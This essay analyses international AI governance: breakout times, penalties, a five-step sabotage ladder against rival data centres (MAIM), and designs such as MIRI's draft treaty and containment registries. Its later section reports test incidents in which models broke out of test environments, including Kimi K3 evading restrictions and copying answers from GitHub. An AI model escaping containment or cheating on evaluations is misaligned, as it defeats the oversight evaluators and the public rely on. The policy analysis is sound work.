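An AI agency could copy the 2015 procedure by making agreed penalties automatic unless members vote to stop them. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* discusses a related idea, generic resolutions that would not affect states in good standing. But governments could still refuse to carry out penalties they oppose, whatever the voting rule.

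### How much time a violator needs

Breakout time is how long a violator would take to acquire a forbidden capability after deciding to break the rules. For uranium, published estimates usually cover only the time needed to enrich enough material for one bomb. Building the weapon takes longer. US officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the 2015 deal and about a year under it. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it was probably less than a week.

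Breakout time had shrunk because Iran had already done most of the enrichment. By the standard formula for enrichment, going from 60% to 90% takes only about 1% of the effort needed to reach 90% from natural uranium. A large stock of AI chips can similarly shorten breakout.

Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on up to 16,384 H100 chips. At the speeds Meta reported, that would take about 67 days. The run in the earlier example, which used 43,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations, would take about three days on the largest known data centre if all its chips could work on the run at the same efficiency.

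Suppose a violator starts just after a monthly inspection. Inspectors find the violation on day 30, take two weeks to rule out a mistake, and report it to a board that votes a week later, on day 51. The table shows how much time would remain for a response.

| Route | Time the violator needs | Time left after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium under the 2015 limits | About 365 days | 314 days |
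| A 10^26 run on 43,000 H100s | 90 days | 39 days |
| A run like Llama 3.1's | About 67 days | 16 days |
| Enriching uranium from Iran's stock in May 2025 | Less than 7 days | None |
| A 10^26 run on the largest known data centre | About 3 days | None |
| Using stolen or released weights | Hours | None |

This schedule is optimistic, given that the IAEA's Board took 15 months just to move from finding Iran in non-compliance to reporting it.

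The 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time by limiting its uranium and centrifuges. To get a year's warning of a 10^26 FLOP training run, an AI agency would have to limit a state to about 10,700 H100s, less than a hundredth of the number in the largest data centre. The United States and China are very unlikely to accept that. The alternative is to monitor large sites continuously and give someone the authority to pause a suspicious run before the board meets. The pause should be short and easy to reverse, since some alarms will be false.

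None of this would help much if someone stole a model's weights. The violator could start using the model at once and make more copies before anyone found the first. Governments would have to rely on defences they had already prepared, such as secure software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

### Penalties for AI violations

Enforcement is easiest when a firm breaks the rules against its own government's wishes, because police could enter its data centre the same day. If the government supports the violation, other countries can use four main penalties, most of which work slowly.

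| Penalty | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off cloud services | Within hours | Little effect on a state with its own data centres |
| Denying new chips | Over months or years | Existing chips keep working |
| Trade sanctions | Usually over months or years | They also harm the countries that impose them |
| Withdrawing shared benefits | Depends on the benefit | The leading states need them least |

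Denying a state new chips would work better as a deterrent than as an emergency brake, because the state could still finish a forbidden training run the next month with the chips it already had. But if the compute used to train frontier models kept growing fivefold a year, a state that started level with its rivals and got no new chips would have a twenty-fifth of their training compute after two years.

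Trade sanctions can also help persuade states to join a treaty, but they deter violations only if governments are likely to impose them. In the ten-state example, a state gains 7 by breaking its promise. If inspectors detect half of all violations and members punish 40% of those, the chance of punishment is 20%, so the penalty would have to exceed 35 to deter a violation.

Withdrawing benefits hurts a state most when it depends on them, as a country would if it relied on the agency for access to advanced models. But a state may accept losing assistance when it wants something else more, as North Korea did when it left the IAEA.

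The United States and China are the most likely to commit the most dangerous violations, because they lead in AI. Both can veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. The United States is also home to Nvidia and the largest cloud companies. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips and chip-making machines from the United States, but Taiwan depends on American protection. China is building its own chip industry, and because it refines most of the world's rare earths, it could retaliate against trade sanctions.

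The most credible penalty between the two leaders is therefore a threat to resume racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Carrying out the threat needs no vote, but it restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a more direct threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power will let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it or escape control, so any power that tries can expect the others to sabotage its project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

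Their ladder of escalation has five steps:

1. Spying on AI developers' communications, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly stealing weights, degrading a training run or making chips fail.
3. Openly attacking data centres or their power supply with computers.
4. Attacking the same targets physically, for instance with missiles.
5. Attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

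Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading powers. A state could put its data centres underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

The proposal addresses two weaknesses of an IAEA-style agency, vetoes and delay. Nobody can veto sabotage, and a prepared cyberattack could disrupt a training run before a board had time to meet. But critics have raised three main objections.

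**Unclear red lines** could lead a state to attack a harmless project or tolerate a dangerous one, since satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. A natural red line would be AI research that AI systems carry out without human control, since Hendrycks and colleagues consider a loss of control highly likely if such research runs at full speed. Inspectors would still have to recognize this research, so the deterrence regime they propose, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would need many of the same checks as a treaty.

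Escalation is the most serious danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should improve their cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce casualties, but the victim might still retaliate. Hatz describes a 2022 proposal to protect AI infrastructure by threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks it. If both leading states adopted that policy, neither could sabotage the other without risking a wider conflict.

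**Dispersed facilities** would leave no single target. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if development becomes less centralized, AI inspectors might help by reporting whether a site follows the rules without revealing its secrets, though they admit this is speculative. Their escalation ladder also includes stealing model weights, which could make the problem worse by creating another copy of a dangerous model to guard.

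Iran provides some evidence about sabotage, although the targets there were nuclear facilities, not data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer attack on Iran's enrichment plant, as a precedent for covert sabotage. The air strikes of 2025 and 2026 did much more damage. In October 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But the strikes of June 2025 ended inspections there, so the agency could no longer account for the uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly delay an AI project while leaving other governments unsure who had copies of its weights. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an open attack by one on the other would be far more dangerous than the strikes on Iran.

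An agency should therefore not rely on MAIM as its enforcement plan. Governments may consider sabotage anyway, which gives them another reason to want inspections that can show a project is harmless.

### When enforcement can be lighter

A state that builds a nuclear bomb does not expect its own bomb to harm it, but a state that builds an uncontrollable AI could be among the AI's first victims. If every member believes this, much weaker penalties are enough to enforce the agreement.

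In the two-state games, each state gets 60 if both hold back, while a state that races alone gets 100 unless there is a disaster. If a state believes that racing alone has a probability *p* of causing disaster, it expects to gain 100(1 − *p*) − 60 by cheating. The table shows the smallest penalty that would remove this gain.

| Risk the state expects | Gain from cheating | Penalty if punishment is certain | Penalty if the chance of punishment is 20% |
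|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| 10% | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 30% | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Above 40%, the agency's main task would be to reassure each side that the other was showing restraint. Evidence that convinced a government of the danger could increase compliance as much as a large penalty would.

This applies only to dangers that the violator shares. A government that steals a model to attack other countries' computer networks may feel safe, so rules against misuse and theft would still need penalties. Fear of a rival can also outweigh fear of an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the first atomic test, which took place after Germany's defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

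Penalties also have to be large enough to deter the member that worries least about the risk, since that member has the most to gain from cheating. A government can easily exaggerate its fears during negotiations, so a better guide to its beliefs is whether it restrains its own developers before a treaty requires it to.

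## Compare the institutional designs on offer

Most of the designs address only part of the problem. Some limit AI development, some check compliance, and others produce the knowledge governments need to do either. Readers can compare them by asking which public good each one supplies, what it controls, how it checks compliance, why states would join, and what happens after a violation.

### Designs that restrict development

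An IAEA-style agency can inspect states to check whether they are keeping a rule, but another agreement has to set that rule, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the IAEA. A proposal for an "IAEA for AI" is therefore incomplete until its supporters specify what rule the agency would enforce. Three other designs offer possible rules.

The strictest design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify,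 and let members intervene to stop a violator's project.

These low limits would gain time. Sixteen H100s running at 30% of their top speed would need more than six years to perform 10^24 operations. In 90 days they could perform only about 3.7 × 10^22. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and methods improve tenfold a year. The capability would stay out of reach of unsupervised clusters for about 3.4 years, compared with two years if the agency supervised only clusters able to complete a run of 10^24 operations.

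The research ban is meant to extend this period. If it slowed progress so that methods improved only twofold a year, the protection would last about 11 years. But the ban is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because governments would have to look for forbidden ideas among their own scientists. MIRI thinks the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concedes that the political will does not exist.

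The club proposed in Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which would deny chips to outsiders, has gentler rules and could start with a smaller group. Each member would regulate its own developers. The United States and its partners already control most of the chip supply, so they could form this club without China. But the club would restrain American firms only as much as Washington chose, and it would give China another reason to build its own chips. Hatz cites a warning from one study that rivals will not see an arrangement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

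The third design, NPT+, comes from Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager's *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). It would limit the spread of advanced AI to a few states, set norms for how they may use it, and give other countries a share of the benefits. According to Hatz, it is partly a response to the difficulty of verification, because it may need less intrusive monitoring.

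Fewer holders would make theft less likely. If each holder independently had a 2% chance a year of losing a dangerous model to thieves, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 6% with three holders and 33% with twenty. But norms of use would do little about a model that escaped during training. The authors also revive the idea of full international control from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, the basis of the Baruch Plan. They acknowledge that this would take much sovereignty from states and has no modern precedent.

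### Designs that set standards or produce knowledge

National regulators handle most oversight of civil aviation, and a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits them against common standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) adapts this system to AI. An international body would certify countries whose regulators enforced agreed AI standards. Members could then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips.

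The aviation system can put pressure on a government. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023, when the regulator regained its rating. The threat of such restrictions was credible because Mexico needed the American market more than the United States needed extra Mexican flights. The same threat would be much weaker against the United States or China, since few countries could do without American AI or Chinese goods.

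Certification would let governments impose detailed safety duties without requiring foreign inspectors to enter every data centre. Hatz describes one possible duty, taken from nuclear regulation and called "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that they have kept specified risks below an agreed level. But even a competent regulator can miss a violation, and the proposal leaves out military AI. Auditors would also depend on the host government for access. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

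**A joint laboratory** would follow the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states share the cost of equipment that few would buy alone. A laboratory that only did safety research would need little enforcement, because members would join to use its facilities and influence its work. But it would need a far larger budget than CERN's to work with frontier models. CERN's budget is below $2 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

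Some supporters want the joint laboratory to build the most advanced AI as well as study its safety. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose that one international institution build such AI while governments forbid it everywhere else. This would leave only one project to contain and end the race, but only if inspectors could enforce the ban. The member states would also have to agree on who controlled the results.

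A scientific panel would require much less of governments. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research, and governments approve its summaries line by line. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* likened the UN's new AI panel to the IPCC. The General Assembly created the AI panel in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year.

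The panel could help most by narrowing the range of estimates for when AI becomes dangerous, but that range would have to shrink a great deal to be as narrow as the one under which some of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups cooperated. Annual reports may also be too slow when leading firms release several models a year. The climate panel's first report, in 1990, helped governments agree on a climate convention two years later, yet global emissions continued to rise. Better knowledge can help governments negotiate, but it does not compensate them for holding back.

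### The narrower proposals of 2026

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. The list had grown to 499 names by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the three main recommendations:

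1. Developers should adopt much stronger containment at once. At first they should "air gap" these models, which means keeping them disconnected from the internet.
2. An international body should standardize safer ways to connect the models, and keep a record of containment failures.
3. Developers must report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

Recent incidents support the case for reporting. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and InfoCom reports that two of the affected companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. If each break-in happened in a single run, an outside inspector who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one. For a 90% chance, the inspector would have needed to check more than half of all the runs. A registry therefore depends on developers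 searching their own records honestly, and it needs a legal duty to report.

The letter does not create such a duty and, as Arab 48 points out, gives the proposed body no legal power over any developer. Governments would have to provide that power, and some may see no need. A few days before the letter appeared, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed with his G7 counterparts a "technology stability board" to evaluate models, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*.

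Yann LeCun did not sign the letter and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. The signatories partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". People who disagree about extinction risk can therefore support the same containment standards.

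An agency would have to test containment systems in use, as well as approving their designs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment based on the British institute's framework, then copied answers from GitHub. Air gapping, or keeping the system disconnected from the internet, would have prevented the copying, but it is practical only for testing because many customers want models that can use the internet. For connected models, the letter leaves the choice of safeguards to the future body.

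A month earlier, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had proposed safeguards for military AI, described in the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks by the US or China on the other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

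These measures could reduce existential risk by preventing an AI malfunction from starting a war. They would not limit how capable models become or stop anyone from stealing them. A hotline also fails if the other side doesn't answer, as when Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University warns that Beijing may need days to decide what to say. But an automated exchange of cyberattacks could escalate within minutes.

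Neither government has endorsed the proposals, but unofficial talks of this kind have influenced policy before. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), retired American general Jack Shanahan credits years of quiet discussion for the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks after the new proposals appeared, the governments announced their own channel for AI incidents. It resembles Jiang's hotline, though they did not say it would connect the two militaries.

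### The designs side by side

The table compares the nine designs. Where a proposal leaves a question open, the entry gives the most likely answer.

| Design | Public good | What it controls | How it checks | Why states would join | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style agency | Restraint and containment | Large clusters of chips | Declarations and inspections | Assurance about rivals, technical help | Report to a board, which votes |
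| MIRI's draft treaty | Restraint | Training, chips and research | Chip tracking, monitored sites, checks on research | Fear of extinction | Members may stop the project |
| Chips for Peace | Restraint and containment | Members' developers, chip exports | National regulators | Chips and shared benefits | Loss of both |
| NPT+ | Containment, restraint in use | Spread of advanced AI | Lighter monitoring | Shared benefits, fewer rivals | Pressure from the leading states |
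| Certification | Common standards, containment | Civilian AI, through regulators | Audits of regulators | Access to markets and chips | Loss of that access |
| Joint safety laboratory | Discoveries | Its own research | Scientific review | Facilities and influence | No rule to break |
| Scientific panel | Knowledge of the risk | Nothing | Review of published research | Low cost | No rule to break |
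| October letter | Containment, lessons from incidents | Models able to carry out cyberattacks | Reports by developers | Lessons from others' failures | Publicity |
| US–China expert plan | Restraint in war | Military uses of AI | No inspections | Fear of accidental war | A call on the hotline |

The last four designs would be the easiest for governments to start because they have little or nothing to enforce. The first two and Chips for Peace could restrain frontier developers directly, but they need the cooperation of the countries where those developers work. Certification falls in between, since its standards could begin with incident reports and later include limits on training.

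### Whether the nuclear comparison helps

The 43 works in Hatz's review deal with the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress how different the two fields are. Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, because she finds that scholars use it for three purposes that do not require the fields to be alike:

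- **Concepts.** Deterrence theory gives researchers precise terms for describing rivalry, including the ways AI differs. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction to data centres.
- **Warnings.** The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid designs that make one country's lead permanent.
- **Options.** Because governments once took the Baruch Plan seriously, it is easier to discuss something equally ambitious for AI.

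The main risk is that people will expect a nuclear-style solution that nobody is offering. For example, coverage of the US–China proposals had "nuclear-style safeguards" in the headline, but the proposals contain no inspections. A reader could easily conclude that the two countries' experts had agreed on something like the IAEA.

The comparison can also make people expect too little. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued against slowing down by contrasting AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." So far he is right that we can't verify what chips are computing, but satellites can already find the largest data centres.

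In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander recommend that experts from the two countries exchange testing methods and ways to reduce risks, without binding commitments or any expectation of arms control. In the Brookings version of the article, they reject a former American official's suggestion that the talks should aim for constraints on both countries' AI. They also think agreed red lines are too much to hope for in the next phase.

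Their approach is more likely to succeed early and might build the trust an agreement needs. But if the countries are racing because neither wants to hold back alone, better testing methods will not be enough to stop them. Negotiators can keep expectations low for the next meeting without ruling out limits later.

Hatz's evidence does not show how often the comparison misleads people. She selected works that derive lessons from nuclear history and excluded those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. That is sensible for a review of lessons, but it leaves out some critics, as well as the headlines and speeches where misunderstanding is most likely. She also notes that there is only one nuclear history, and that we cannot know how it would have turned out with different institutions.

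The third purpose can itself create false hopes, because an ambitious precedent widens the debate partly by making a difficult proposal seem achievable. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for international red lines on AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Transformer reports that their statement did not specify the red lines. No agreement that governments had published by December 2026 included such mechanisms.

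Hatz's defence therefore works well for research that examines a particular nuclear institution and explains where it fits, but less well for the slogan "an IAEA for AI". Advocates could avoid much of the confusion by naming the function they want to copy, such as regular inspections or automatic sanctions, and saying who would have the power to carry it out.

### Combining the designs

According to Hatz, several scholars recommend combining functions from different institutions because no single model fits AI. An assessor can start with a particular danger and choose designs that together cover all five questions about it.

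The October letter's registry and certification would work well together against accidental escapes from AI companies. A country would receive a certificate only if its laws required developers to report containment failures. That requirement would give the registry the legal force it lacks. National regulators could inspect the companies, and the registry would help them learn from failures abroad. This combination would still not cover military projects, and it could do little if the United States or China refused to take part.

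The registry also has to avoid discouraging honest reports. Toby Walsh, who signed the letter, compares the proposed body's work to air accident investigation. Under ICAO's rules, such investigations should prevent future accidents, not assign blame. But the signatories want their registry to serve accountability as well as learning. A firm that expects a fine for every report may stop looking for incidents. Regulators could therefore reduce penalties for failures that firms report promptly and impose heavy ones for concealment.

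The United States and China could slow a race between them by agreeing to limit training runs and asking an IAEA-style agency to check compliance. They could use their incident channel to clear up false alarms before either resumed racing. The limit would give other countries a chance to catch up, and the two governments could respond with the export controls proposed in Chips for Peace. China would first have to join the group of countries applying those controls, since it would not accept a limit from countries that were denying it chips. Even then, export controls would not stop someone from copying a model that a developer had already published.

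A joint laboratory could develop safety methods, the scientific panel could assess them, and certified regulators could require firms to use them, since some firms might not adopt them voluntarily. But each step could take years, and the laboratory might never find a method that works for the most capable models. Without a limit on development in the meantime, firms could build those models before such a method is in use.

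The most complete combination would join MIRI's treaty to a single international laboratory. The treaty would stop dangerous development elsewhere, while the laboratory continued the research under close supervision. This would deal with the race and leave far fewer places from which a model could escape. It would also put enormous power in one institution, where a single error or takeover could affect everyone. Members would have to decide in advance who could use the laboratory's most advanced systems and what evidence would justify lifting the treaty's ban.

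With several institutions, governments can also choose to join only the least demanding one. A country could send experts to the scientific panel and advertise its support for AI safety while rejecting every limit on its own firms. Members could discourage this by tying the benefits of one institution to participation in another, for example by letting only certified countries use the joint laboratory's computers. The incident registry should stay open to every country, because even a government that rejects all the other institutions may have failures that others need to know about.
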